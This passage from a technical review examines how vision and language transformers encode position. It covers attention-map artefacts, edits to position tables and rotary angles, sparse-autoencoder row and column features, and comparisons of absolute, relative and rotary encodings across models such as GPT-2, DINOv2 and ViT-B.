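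Patches with long vectors contain more information about the whole image than normal patches do. A classifier given a single patch vector identifies aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy when the vector is long and 17.1% when it is normal. Position is harder to recover from long vectors. A linear probe finds the exact position of 41.7% of normal patches and 22.8% of patches with long vectors, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 patches. Its wrong guesses are therefore off by an average of about 1.4 patches for normal vectors and 6.6 for long ones. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses uninformative patches as storage and discards their local information. The probe may exaggerate this loss if it was trained mainly on normal patches, because long vectors could encode position differently.

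Artefacts like these distort maps because each row of weights sums to 1. If one background patch receives 80% of the attention, the others share 20%, and a plot scaled to the largest weight shows them as nearly black. In a single head, removing the artefact's column and rescaling the row recovers the relative weights of the other patches exactly, since softmax preserves their ratios. This doesn't work for maps averaged over heads, as many published maps are, because the artefact's share of the attention differs between heads. In maps averaged over images, artefacts could also look like a preference for edge positions, because plain background is more common near the edges of photographs.

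Darcet and colleagues solved the problem by training models with register tokens, which removed the long vectors from the patches and made the maps smoother. On one test of finding objects without labels, DINOv2's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4, although CLIP-style models did slightly worse. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to particular neurons and gets a similar effect without retraining by editing those neurons' activity.

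Vector length does not reliably identify these artefacts in a map. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on more models and found that some patches in DINOv2-L dominate the attention map although their output vectors have normal length. They also found long vectors in some small models, whereas the original study had linked long vectors mainly to large models. The DINOv2 model in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* has registers and the supervised model does not, so artefacts could explain some of the difference between the two.

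Language models have a similar problem. More than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separator tokens, which mark the ends of passages. On a map, this can look like attention to the last position. In many language models, the first token attracts most of the attention, which looks like a preference for position 0. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) tested this by moving the special start token to position 8 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and the attention moved with it. Putting a rare word at position 0 in its place suppressed the effect there. In these two models, the attention depends on the token rather than its position. But a Qwen model with no start token still attended almost entirely to position 0, and in GPT-2 the first position attracts attention whatever the text. A map of ordinary input therefore cannot show whether the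 token or its position causes the attention.

One reason for such columns is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) shows this in a simplified model where only one token in each sequence matters. Heads that do not focus on that token have to put their weight on irrelevant ones, and their maps are noisy. A variant of softmax whose weights can add up to less than 1 reduces this noise. A regular pattern in a trained model could therefore be the head's default when no token is relevant to it.

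### Is attention an explanation?

A dispute about attention in language processing bears on all of these findings. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), studied text classifiers and question-answering models built mostly on recurrent networks. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that the researchers could often substitute very different weights without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that no trained model had produced those substitute weights. When they trained models to produce such weights, the weights were less useful as guides to the task than ordinary attention. They also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation.

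The dispute matters less for some claims about position than for others. An attention map is enough to show that a head attends to the previous token, which is a claim about the attention weights, but not that the model needs this head to know word order, which is a claim about the output. For example, Clark and colleagues found that BERT's attention to separator tokens is high from about layer 5 onward, but the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is very small, so changing them slightly would barely change the predictions. They suggest that heads attend to separators when their usual function does not apply.

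However, small gradients show only that small changes in attention to separators have little effect, and removing that attention entirely could still have a large effect. The pruning by Voita and colleagues comes closer to testing what positional heads contribute, although it removes whole heads and leaves the position signal unchanged.

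## Changing position signals in trained models

Inspecting a model's position embeddings can show that they contain a grid, but not whether the rest of the model uses it. Testing this requires changing the embeddings, keeping everything else fixed and comparing the outputs.

Such interventions can mislead too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push a model's internal vectors outside their normal range. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains, this shift is harmless if later layers ignore its directions, but it can also produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the model never normally uses. Zeroing a whole position table is a drastic edit because every token had a position vector during training. A fair test therefore needs a similar edit that leaves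 position unchanged as a control.

### Averaging the rows of GPT-2's table

The smallest GPT-2 has several heads that attend mainly to the previous token. If these heads located that token by comparing neighbouring rows of the position table, they would fail once neighbouring rows were identical. Splitting the table into groups of ten consecutive rows and replacing each row with its group's average makes the rows within each group identical.

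The main previous-token heads, in layers 2, 3 and 4 (counting from 0), keep nearly the same attention maps after this edit. The model still copies text in the right order. After about a dozen worked examples, it starts its copy of "apple orange" with "apple" and its copy of "orange apple" with "orange", with more than 99% confidence in both cases. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100 rows.

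Averaging in groups of 10, however, removes only fine detail. The fastest waves in GPT-2's table repeat about every 51 tokens. These waves keep 94% of their height when averaged in groups of 10 and 2% in groups of 50, so the helix survives averaging in groups of 10. The test shows that GPT-2 doesn't need its table to tell position 100 from position 101, but the model may still use the helix to tell position 100 from position 400.

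The exact order probably comes from the causal mask instead. Some early heads spread their attention over all the preceding tokens, so their output to the residual stream changes steadily along the text. Feeding the model one word repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the mean isolates this signal. By layer 2, it forms a new helix in nearly the same three dimensions as the helix in the position embedding table, but with a different shape.

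The early previous-token heads seem to use this signal to give later positions higher scores, while also giving a low score to any token that matches the current one. The mask removes the tokens after the current one and the low score rules out the current token, so the previous token gets the highest score. If this account is right, the pattern should break when the same word occurs twice in a row, and it does. A head in layer 4 then appears to combine the output of the earlier heads into a much cleaner pattern.

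Two further edits support this account. Averaging the layer-2 signal in groups of ten badly damages the previous-token head in that layer, although averaging the original table did not. Stopping every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts the head in layer 4, even though the position table is unchanged. The evidence is mostly attention maps for a few prompts, so it is stronger for these heads than for GPT-2 as a whole.

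García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, reached a similar conclusion from a different task. Given "The Wreck Vibe Zipper", GPT-2 can produce WVZ, and four attention heads do most of the copying. To copy the first letter, these heads must find the first capital. Swapping the position vectors of the first and third capitals barely changed where the heads attended. The researchers then swapped how much the two capitals attend to the start of the text. This amount normally falls with distance from the start, so it indicates position. The second swap had a larger effect, and both swaps together moved the average prediction from the first letter to the third.

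The null result for the position vectors is weaker than it looks because the two capitals are only four tokens apart, and a smooth table gives such close positions similar vectors. García-Carrasco and colleagues found little effect from either kind of swap when the capitals were closer together.

The first position vector in GPT-2's table clearly affects attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* measures how much attention tokens in the second half of a 40-token text give to the first position in layers 4 to 11. The average is 56.3%, whereas even attention would give 3.4%. Replacing the first position vector with a copy of the second cuts the average to 1.7%, while zeroing the first token's own embedding leaves it at 56.1%.

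The first position vector affects attention indirectly. The first feed-forward layer turns it into a signal with very large values in three of the 768 coordinates, and later heads respond to those values. Exchanging the transformed signals of the first two positions lowers the attention to 3.5%. But the first position vector lies far from the helix, so its large effect is not evidence that GPT-2 uses the helix.

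### Row and column features in vision transformers

A vision transformer has no causal mask to fall back on. Mannes and colleagues edited the position signal inside four ViT-B models with learned tables and grids of 14 by 14 patches. One is DINO, and the other three learned from labels: a standard supervised model, AugReg and SAM. (SAM here refers to sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method, and not to the segmentation model of the same name.)

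For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states entering block 2, after the first two of twelve layers. It writes a hidden state as

$$h = b + \sum_k f_k d_k + e,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $f_k$ is how active the feature is, and $e$ is the reconstruction error. The dictionary has 3,840 features, of which at most 64 are active at once. One can edit a feature by changing $f_k$ and adding up the terms again.

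For every patch, the researchers then picked the feature most concentrated in a row and the one most concentrated in a column. Many patches share features, so this left 18 to 24 distinct features per model. The supervised model has 20, ten for rows and ten for columns. In each group, nine of the ten features respond to a narrow band of the image, at most two patches wide, and between them these bands span the whole grid. The bands stay in place when the photograph changes and when the patches are shuffled.

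The search was for features concentrated in rows and columns, so finding bands is unsurprising. It would have missed a feature for a round spot in the centre, for example. Bands also need not encode the order of the rows, as the 3 by 3 grid table shows. The effects of removing the features are stronger evidence.

In the supervised model, a linear probe identifies a patch's exact position from the autoencoder's reconstruction 99.7% of the time. Accuracy falls to 95.9% after zeroing four of the 20 features, 60.5% after zeroing eight, and 22.9% after zeroing all of them. Zeroing 20 random features leaves accuracy at 99.1%. Later layers do not restore the lost information, because the model adds its position vectors only once. Rotary models, by contrast, partly rebuild position after losing it.

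The row and column features are also largely separate. Removing the supervised model's row features lowers the $R^2$ of a row probe from 0.99 to 0.52, and removing its column features lowers the $R^2$ of a column probe from 0.99 to 0.71. In all four models, the probe for the other axis keeps an $R^2$ of at least 0.92.

Mannes and colleagues noticed a flaw in the random control. The positional features are active on 14% to 31% of tokens, but half of the dictionary is active on fewer than 0.5%, so most randomly chosen features are inactive on a typical patch. The researchers therefore drew new random sets that matched the positional features in how often and how strongly they fire. Zeroing these sets still left position readable and the spatial pattern intact.

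A more serious complication is that the edits above also discarded the reconstruction error $e$, so the model lost everything the autoencoder had failed to capture as well as the positional features. When the researchers added $e$ back and zeroed only those features, the probe recovered to between 57% and 93%, depending on the model. The hidden states therefore hold positional information in at least two places, the features and the remainder. The remainder still distinguishes patches but no longer gives neighbours similar vectors, since the spatial similarity distance correlation (SSDC) stayed low, at 0.07 to 0.25.

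To trace where the grid comes from, the researchers also ran the supervised model on images with shuffled patches and replaced the first feed-forward layer's output with its output from a normal run. This restored 80% to 83% of the SSDC that the shuffle had removed from the last block. Output from a different image, at the same positions, restored just as much, but it reduced classification accuracy from 48.3% to 0.6%. The copied output therefore carries position independently of the image. As in GPT-2, the first feed-forward layer strongly shapes the position signal that later layers receive.

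### Moving position between patches

The table shows whether the supervised model's classifier depends on these features. All feature edits except the first keep the reconstruction error.

| Edit | Exact patch decoded | SSDC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.76 | 81.2% |
| Positional features zeroed, error discarded | 16.6% | 0.22 | 50.3% |
| Positional features zeroed | 67.2% | 0.25 | 61.5% |
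| Matched random features zeroed | – | 0.76 | 76.6% |
| Features swapped with the same patch of another image | 99.9% | 0.76 | 80.8% |
| Features swapped with another patch of the same image | 61.3% | 0.14 | 56.0% |
| Whole position table zeroed | 0.6% | 0.01 | 24.9% |
| Whole position table permuted | 100.0% | 0.01 | 28.5% |

(The probe in the second row used fewer images than the one that gave 22.9%.)

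The two swaps make the best comparison because both insert feature values that occur naturally in the model. Swapping features between images at the same patch preserves the position they encode, and lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points in any of the three classifiers. Swapping features between patches of one image scrambles that position, and lowers accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than the first swap. In one example, the second swap changes the prediction from a coffee pot to a water jug, although the image's pixels are unchanged.

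In all three classifiers, swapping within an image does more damage than zeroing. Wrong position information may be worse than none. Part of the damage could also come from a conflict that never arises in normal use, since the features now indicate one position while the reconstruction error still indicates another.

Mannes and colleagues conclude that the features explain most of the effect of spatial structure on classification, but the share may be closer to half. Permuting the whole table lowers the supervised model's score by 52.7 points, and swapping the features lowers it by 25.1, about half as much. The shares for AugReg and SAM are also close to half. But the comparison is uneven, because permuting the table also disturbs the first two blocks.

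Permuting the position vectors is also equivalent to shuffling the image's patches. The model receives a set of pairs, each with a patch and a position vector, and both edits produce the same set. The 28.5% in the last row is therefore the model's accuracy on photographs cut into squares and rearranged. Any classifier that was trained on ordinary photographs and uses its position vectors would have trouble with those images, whatever the vectors looked like.

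The swaps show that the model depends on which position vector each patch gets, but not that it needs neighbouring positions to have similar vectors. In the Latin square experiments, models with random, untrained position vectors solved almost 99% of the test puzzles. If a ViT with frozen random position vectors also learned to classify photographs, swapping those vectors would presumably lower its accuracy too.

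The accuracy lost by removing a trained model's position signal doesn't measure how much position information is worth. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT from scratch without any position signal, and its accuracy was less than three points lower than with one. Removing the signal from a trained model can lower accuracy by more than 50 points because all its other weights were learned with the signal present.

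*SEIS* (2026) compares three ways of damaging the position table in a trained ViT, using a score for how consistently the model's features change when the image is transformed. The score falls from 0.56 to 0.47 without position vectors, 0.46 with shuffled ones and 0.45 with random noise. These small differences between types of damage fit the similar accuracies for the zeroed and permuted tables above. The type of damage matters more in SAM, where accuracy is 40.0% with a zeroed table and 23.1% with a permuted one.

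### Identical pixels at different positions

Shi and colleagues compared the vectors of identical patches in two overlapping crops of a photograph. Differences between the vectors could have come from the patches' positions or from their surroundings. To separate the two causes, they ran a second experiment in which they gave matching patches the same position signal in both crops. The results below are for crops offset by three patches.

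| Model | Similarity, usual positions | Similarity, matched positions | Share of the gap to 1 that closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 74% |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.87 | 59% |
| DINO | 0.96 | 0.98 | 37% |
| DINOv2 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 11% |
| DINOv3 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 89% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.69 | 0.62 | None |

Most of the difference between the crops comes from position for the supervised ViT and DINOv3, but matching the positions changes little for DINOv2. As the offset grows from one patch to three, DINOv2's similarity falls by 0.15 with the usual positions and by 0.17 with matched ones. This fall must therefore have a cause other than position, probably the patches' surroundings, although it had seemed to fit the finding that DINOv2 preserves its grid.

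Shi and colleagues say that matching the positions consistently restores similarity in all the models, but the similarity falls at offsets of two and three patches in SigLIP2, an image model trained partly on paired text.

### Matching points between two cameras

The same researchers also tested how position vectors affect stereo matching. A stereo pair shows one scene from two side-by-side cameras, so each point appears in the same row of both images but slightly shifted. The shift depends on the point's distance from the cameras. For 370 pairs from Spring, a dataset of rendered scenes, they compared each feature in the left image with the features along the same row of the right image and estimated the shift from the similarities.

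They ran the models with position signals intact, zeroed, shuffled the same way for both images, and shuffled separately for each. The table gives the mean error in pixels for images 448 pixels wide.

| Model | Encoding | Intact | Zeroed | Same shuffle | Separate shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Absolute | 11.40 | 24.21 | 8.35 | 63.86 |
| DINOv2 | Absolute | 12.64 | 38.08 | 9.93 | 65.29 |
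| Segment Anything | Absolute | 19.67 | 47.07 | 9.56 | 58.10 |
| CLIP | Absolute | 21.39 | 53.80 | 19.24 | 66.75 |
| BEiT | Relative | 28.98 | 46.31 | 42.72 | 60.57 |
| SwinV2 | Relative | 27.53 | 33.99 | 11.74 | 44.72 |
| DINOv3 | Rotary | 11.66 | 51.89 | 60.36 | 60.51 |

Shi and colleagues shuffle the position vectors in the same way for both images. This destroys the grid, yet it lowers the error in all seven models with absolute encodings for which they report the result. They conclude that matching depends mainly on whether the two images use consistent position vectors, and less on whether those vectors describe the true layout.

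The design of the test offers a simpler explanation. Most of the shifts in this dataset are smaller than one patch, so the correct match is usually the patch at the same place in the grid, or one right beside it. Any position vector that the two images share at the same place will therefore favour the correct match. In an ordinary table, neighbouring positions have similar vectors, so a vector only narrows the match to a region. Shuffling the table gives neighbours unrelated vectors, so each one identifies a single patch, and the error can fall without any improvement in the model's understanding of the scene.

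The test's error measure probably exaggerates the improvement. The estimated shift is an average over all candidates, weighted by similarity, so weak matches far away can add a lot of error. If 90% of the weight lies on the right spot and 10% lies 100 pixels to one side, the error is 10 pixels, even though the best match is correct. For DINO, the true shift is among the five best candidates for 56.0% of pixels with the intact table and 56.4% after the shared shuffle. Since the best matches hardly change, the lower error must come mostly from distant candidates losing weight.

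Results from zeroing the position tables also need careful interpretation. Without position vectors, Segment Anything's error more than doubles, but the true shift is still among its five best candidates about 57% of the time. In the supervised ViT, zeroing the table makes almost all patches look alike. The cosine similarity of patches three rows and three columns apart rises from 0.62 to 0.999, probably because one large component shared by all patches outweighs the rest. A model in that state may match badly for reasons other than missing position information.

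The stereo test would be more informative with a baseline that always answers "no shift", which might do as well as many of the models when most shifts are smaller than a patch. Adding image pairs with shifts of several patches would also help, because a shared label would then favour the wrong match and the benefit of the shared shuffle should disappear.

The effect of shared labels also appears outside this dataset. *INSID3* shows that when DINOv3 compares two different photographs, a patch in one often responds strongly to the patch at the same place in the other.

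However, DINOv3's stereo result is puzzling. Using the same shuffle for both images is equivalent to cutting them up, rearranging the pieces identically, running the model and putting the features back in order. Two identical images would then match perfectly, even under a rotary encoding. The images in a stereo pair are nearly identical, so a shared shuffle should work better than separate ones. But the errors are almost equal, at 60.36 and 60.51, as are those of MLCD, the other rotary model, at 59.36 and 59.39. Perhaps the code did not apply the same shuffle to both images in these two models.

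### Why a small position signal can have large effects

In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition*, most of the energy in the attention scores came from content. This is compatible with the large losses from editing position signals, because energy measures the size of the scores, not which choices depend on them.

Suppose a head compares 196 patches. Ten show the object that the head responds to and have a content score of 10, and the others have 0. Position adds 2 to the score of one of the ten. Position then contributes only 0.4% of the total squared score, but it raises that patch's share of the attention from 10% to 45%. It has this effect because the ten patches have equal content scores and the background patches receive almost no attention.

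Absolute position vectors also affect more than attention scores. They enter the values that heads copy, and they pass through the feed-forward layers, which can amplify them, as happens with the first position vector in GPT-2. Attention scores from a single layer don't capture these effects. An edit near the input changes all of these effects at once and alters the input to every later layer.

A position signal can also be small and still easy to read. VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from several photographs, starts from DINOv2's features. Shi and colleagues gave it two crops offset by three patches and tracked the patches that show the same pixels. By the last layers, the vectors of matching patches have a cosine similarity close to 1, yet a small network can still read each patch's row and column from them almost perfectly. Matching patches have different positions in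 their grids, so the position information must lie in the tiny part of the vectors that still differs.

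## Absolute, relative and rotary encodings compared

Many current models use rotary encoding or relative biases instead of a learned position table, so they have no table to inspect or edit. Some recent language models also have attention layers with no position signal. Comparing these designs helps separate what a position table contributes from what images, text and attention produce without one.

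### Five versions of a small vision transformer

Mannes trained small vision transformers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One version had a learned position table, another had a sinusoidal table, a third used rotary encoding, and a fourth had no position signal. For a fifth, Mannes kept the position vectors in place but randomly reshuffled the patches at every training step. Each result is an average over four seeds.

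Mannes then measured SSDC under the permutation control, which shuffles the patches' contents. With either kind of table, SSDC peaks within the first few layers and then levels off or declines slightly. With rotary encoding, it rises gradually through the network. In the version without a position signal and the one with shuffled training, it is close to zero at every layer.

If the position vectors were learned, the collapse after shuffled training follows from the design. Every patch was equally likely to get every vector, so training could not make the vectors for positions 5 and 6 more alike than those for positions 5 and 190. A learned table can form a grid only if each index consistently refers to the same place in the image.

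Jelassi and colleagues showed with consistently rearranged photographs that the link does not have to follow the order of the image. A stable link is also not sufficient, because their model trained on random noise had one and still learned no spatial pattern.

Mannes also tested the models on degraded images. The last two columns show the share of its normal accuracy that each version lost.

| Position signal | Normal accuracy | Lost under heavy JPEG compression | Lost under blur |
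|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 64.1% | 43.5% | 18.4% |
| Sinusoidal table | 65.7% | 43.5% | 20.8% |
| Rotary | 69.0% | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| None | 56.8% | 64.6% | 29.8% |
| Shuffled training | 56.0% | 63.0% | 24.3% |

Mannes concludes that robustness depends mainly on having a stable position signal and secondarily on the type of encoding. The type still matters a good deal, since under compression the gap between rotary encoding and the learned table is nearly two thirds as large as the gap between the learned table and no signal.

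The results also don't show that robustness requires a grid. A frozen table of random vectors would give each position a fixed vector without making neighbours similar. Testing a model with such a table would show whether fixed vectors are enough for robustness or whether neighbours must also be similar.

When Mannes shortened the learned position vectors at inference, SSDC and robustness fell together. At 40% of their normal length, the vectors no longer raised SSDC in the first block, and compression reduced accuracy by 63%. But shorter vectors are weaker relative to image content, so both measures should fall whether or not one causes the other. Mannes acknowledges this problem.

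### Removing rows or columns from a rotary model

In a later study of larger, pretrained models, Mannes and colleagues edited the rotations directly. In their ViT-B models, each attention head has queries and keys of 64 numbers, grouped into 32 pairs. Half of the pairs rotate by an angle that depends on the patch's row, and the other half by one that depends on its column. Setting the angles in one half to zero removes that coordinate from attention without changing any learned weights.

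They did this in four rotary models. They also trained probes on shuffled images to predict each patch's row or column from the hidden states entering block 4. Chance accuracy is 7.1%.

| Model | All rotations on | Row rotations off | Column rotations off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver ViT-B | row 66%, column 63% | row 8%, column 63% | row 72%, column 8% |
| ViT-B with one register | row 70%, column 69% | row 8%, column 70% | row 74%, column 8% |
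| DINOv3 ViT-B | row 75%, column 77% | row 8%, column 70% | row 82%, column 8% |
| Naver ViT-S | row 36%, column 50% | row 8%, column 50% | row 31%, column 8% |

The row probe has to fail when the row rotations are off, because the patches are shuffled and nothing else distinguishes one row from another. The column probe barely changes, except in DINOv3, where it loses 7 points. This result is more informative because it shows that these models can compute one coordinate without the other.

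The separation is partly built in. For a fixed query and key, the score under this kind of rotary encoding is

$$F(\Delta x) + G(\Delta y),$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical offsets. Chu and colleagues show that with identical queries and keys this sum gives a cross-shaped similarity map. A learned table has to acquire its cross from images, but a rotary model starts with one.

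### How a rotary model finds absolute position

Rotations encode only the offset between two patches, yet the probes recover absolute rows and columns. Most of this information comes from the edge of the image. At block 4, the probes are right for 95–100% of patches on the border but only 14–56% of those at the centre. For example, a head that attends to the patch above has no target in the top row, so its output there can differ from its output elsewhere.

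The class token and registers could also serve as reference points, since they have no place on the grid. When Mannes and colleagues blocked all attention from patches to these tokens, accuracy on border patches stayed at 72–91%. The tokens still matter, especially in DINOv3, where blocking this attention reduced SSDC at block 4 from 0.95 to 0.19.

### Rebuilding position in later blocks

A rotary model reapplies its rotations in every block. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in only the first six of twelve blocks. By the last block, SSDC had recovered 50–71% of the difference between a model with no rotations and an unmodified one.

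Recovery depends on how many later blocks still have rotations. In Naver ViT-B, SSDC recovers fully when only the first three blocks lack rotations, but by only 28% when the first nine do. DINOv3 relies more on rotations in its early blocks. With rotations in only the first six blocks, it keeps 85% of its normal SSDC by this measure, compared with 48% for Naver ViT-B.

Accuracy remains below normal even when the grid is partly recovered. Turning off the rotations in the first six blocks lowers Naver ViT-B's accuracy from 84.6% to 70.5% and Naver ViT-S's from 81.3% to 48.7%.

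Some heads contribute more to the recovery than others, and most of the important ones restore mainly one coordinate. In Naver ViT-B, keeping head 6's rotations off during the recovery lowers the row probe's score by 5.2 points and the column probe's by 0.1. In the three models with a classifier, removing the rotations of the head that restores the most SSDC lowers accuracy by a further 4.3 to 7.6 points, more than removing those of any other head. When the early rotations are intact, the same edit lowers accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points.

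"Head 6" here means the head numbered 6 in each of six blocks. These heads share no weights, so the experiment does not identify a single component that rebuilds position.

"Rebuilding" may also be a misleading name for what the late blocks do, because they apply rotations whether or not anything is missing. In Naver ViT-B, the heads that matter most for SSDC at the last block in normal use are largely the same ones that matter during recovery (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.88), so much of the recovery there may be what the late blocks normally do. In DINOv3 the correlation is only 0.27, but its top three heads have nearly equal recovery scores, so their ranking is uncertain.

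### Does the encoding cause these differences?

DeiT-III ViT-B, which has a learned position table, and Naver ViT-B, which uses rotary encoding, are the one pair in the study that differ in encoding but follow the same training recipe. Their accuracies are 84.58% and 84.64%. Under the permutation control, SSDC in DeiT-III is 0.57 before the first block, rises to 0.84 in the middle and falls to 0.38 by the last block. In Naver ViT-B, it starts at 0.03 and rises to 0.46.

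The two models must differ at the start, because one adds position vectors before the first block and the other has not yet applied any rotations. The later difference is better evidence that the encoding changes how position information develops across blocks, but the comparison includes only one trained model of each kind. The two models are equally accurate, so these different internal patterns can support the same performance.

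A hybrid ViT-B with both a position table and rotations allows a comparison within one set of weights, so a difference in training cannot explain the results. With the rotations off, SSDC stays close to normal through block 6, then falls to 0.09 by the last block, compared with 0.43 normally. With the table removed instead, SSDC starts near zero and climbs to 0.42. The table thus supplies the grid in early blocks, and the rotations supply it in late ones.

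But the hybrid learned to use both signals together, so it may use each one differently than a model with only that signal would. DeiT-III has no rotations and still has an SSDC of 0.38 at the last block, so a position table can support spatial structure in late blocks without them.

The hybrid also shows that a model can classify poorly even when a probe can read patch positions from it. When the hybrid's rotations are turned off, a probe at block 4 identifies a patch's exact position 88.6% of the time, slightly more often than with them on, but the model's accuracy falls from 80.5% to 37.4%.

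Mannes and colleagues note that they edited features in one group of models and rotations in the other, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable. All their models are small or medium-sized and use images of 224 by 224 pixels. Their attention measurements don't explain what the rebuilding heads compute.

Sparse autoencoders extracted row and column features from the models with tables but not from the rotary ones. This is only weak evidence that rotary models lack such features, because in Naver ViT-B just passing the hidden states through the autoencoder raised SSDC by up to 0.21.

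### Relative biases as maps of offsets

Relative biases are easier to interpret than position vectors because each one is a single number added directly to an attention score, with no query or key matrix in between that could suppress it.

*Swin Transformer* (2021) limits attention to windows of $M$ by $M$ patches. Offsets along each axis run from $-(M-1)$ to $M-1$, so each head has a table of $(2M-1)$ by $(2M-1)$ biases. For windows 7 patches wide, this is a 13 by 13 map that one can plot directly. The model did better with these biases than with absolute position embeddings, and using both was slightly worse than using the biases alone.

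Such maps vary from head to head. In *LeViT* (2021), another image model, some are nearly uniform, others give more weight to nearby positions, and a few give more weight to vertical or horizontal neighbours. One has a pattern that repeats every two positions, possibly because the next stage of the network keeps only some of the positions. The biases range from −20 to 7. Only differences within a head matter, because softmax cancels any constant added to all of a head's biases. A difference of 20 reduces one position's attention weight relative to another's by a factor of nearly 500 million.

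Interpolation can also make these maps look smoother than training alone would. Like a ViT's position table, a bias table can be interpolated to fit a new window size, as *Swin Transformer V2* (2021) describes for the original Swin.

The language model T5 has 32 biases per head and groups distant offsets together. According to *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), offsets of one and two can have different biases, offsets of 40, 50 and 60 may share one, and all offsets beyond 128 share one. Steps in a plot of T5's biases therefore come from this grouping, not from the text. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023) plots the biases of a T5 encoder, in which one head favours nearby tokens and another distant ones.

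Applying softmax to the biases gives a head's positional kernel, which is its attention when content is equal. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) does this for T5-style models trained on simple commands and finds several heads that give one offset much more weight than the others.

When offsets are grouped, the total attention a group receives depends on how many tokens it contains as well as on its bias. If a head gives all tokens more than 128 places away a bias 5 lower than the previous token's, the last token of a 512-token passage has 383 such distant tokens. Each gets only 0.7% as much attention as the previous token, but together they get about 2.6 times as much. A plot with one cell per group would therefore make this head look far more local than it is.

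Learned spatial structure can also vary with depth. *Rethinking and Improving Relative Position Encoding for Vision Transformer* (2021) plots the weights that a relative encoding adds to attention on a 14 by 14 grid. They favour neighbouring patches in the first block, but this pattern has disappeared by block 10. Plotting ALiBi's distance penalties would not reveal learned structure, because its designers fixed the penalty for each head before training (*Train Short, Test Long*, 2021).

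A clear bias map also does not guarantee a clear pattern in the hidden states. Shi and colleagues found that BEiT's patch vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.999 at every offset tested, even with weakened biases, and inferred that the model lacks locality. But Walmer and colleagues found BEiT heads that attend to particular neighbours. A large component shared by all the patch vectors could hide smaller differences between them.

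### Language models without position encodings

Haviv and colleagues showed that a causal mask lets a language model learn position without any position encoding. Smaller models, too, do almost as well without a table of position embeddings. At 125 million parameters, perplexity was 22.15 without the table and 22.04 with it. ALiBi did better than both, at 19.94, and also had the lowest perplexity at 1.3 billion parameters.

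Yet a probe recovered absolute position less accurately from the ALiBi model than from the model without any position encoding. How well a probe recovers absolute position is therefore a poor guide to how well a model predicts text. In the model without an encoding, the probe was more accurate near the start of the text, which resembles the border effect in rotary image models.

Explicit encodings may mainly help a model learn faster. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) compares a rotary model with one that has no encoding, both trained on 16 billion tokens. The rotary model had a lower loss throughout training. The paper argues that without an encoding, attention patterns based on position can develop only at a limited rate, and its gradient measurements support this.

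Some newer models combine attention over the whole text, without a position signal, with layers that mix only nearby tokens. Kimi K3 is one example. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how the local layers can supply relative position. Suppose a layer replaces each token's vector with the average over the last $w$ tokens, and the original vectors are unrelated. Two outputs $d$ positions apart then share $w-d$ of their $w$ terms, so their cosine similarity is

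$$1 - \frac{d}{w} \quad\text{for } d < w,$$

and 0 beyond that. If each output instead averages over all $n$ tokens so far, the similarity to the output $d$ places earlier is $\sqrt{(n-d)/n}$. With a window of 128, outputs 64 positions apart have a similarity of 0.5 anywhere in the text. With full averaging, the similarity is already 0.97 after 1,000 tokens and 0.996 after 8,000, so distances become hard to tell apart.

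Dawes and colleagues found the predicted decline with distance in models with up to 350 million parameters, and it strengthened during training. They also report that earlier probes by Puvvada and colleagues could not recover absolute position from models of this kind. Such a model can therefore have information about distance without a vector for each position.

Averaging hidden states over many texts, as Song and Zhong do, could miss this information completely. In the simplified example, neighbouring outputs are similar because they contain the same words. If the original vectors average to zero over many texts, the outputs at every position do too, so the position component is zero.

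### When absolute position has a fixed meaning

A learned table might have an advantage when the same part of every image shows the same thing. Chu and colleagues compared position encodings on five datasets, including palm prints aligned using the gaps between the fingers.

| Dataset | Learned table | Rotary |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 57.0% | 64.8% |
| Fingerprints | 88.5% | 96.2% |
| Retinal scans | 71.2% | 74.0% |
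| Aligned palm prints | 85.5% | 78.0% |
| Satellite images | 94.7% | 91.4% |

The paper concludes that learned tables work better when coordinates have a consistent meaning, and rotary encoding works better when objects move around. The palm prints fit this explanation, but the satellite images fit it poorly because a field or road can appear anywhere in them, even though they all have the same scale.

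Each result in the table comes from one training run, so small gaps may not be reliable. The learned embeddings' advantage on palm prints also depends on the rotary formula, since one of the paper's own rotary variants reached 82.2%. A more direct test would shift the palm prints at random and check whether that advantage disappears.

Rotary encoding's accuracy lead on photographs may also depend on training. It was nearly 8 points on this small dataset and 5 points in Mannes's models, but DeiT-III and Naver ViT-B, trained on all of ImageNet, are equally accurate.

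### What one can inspect and edit

| Design | What one can inspect | What one can edit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | A vector for each position | Any position's vector | Later layers may ignore or transform the pattern |
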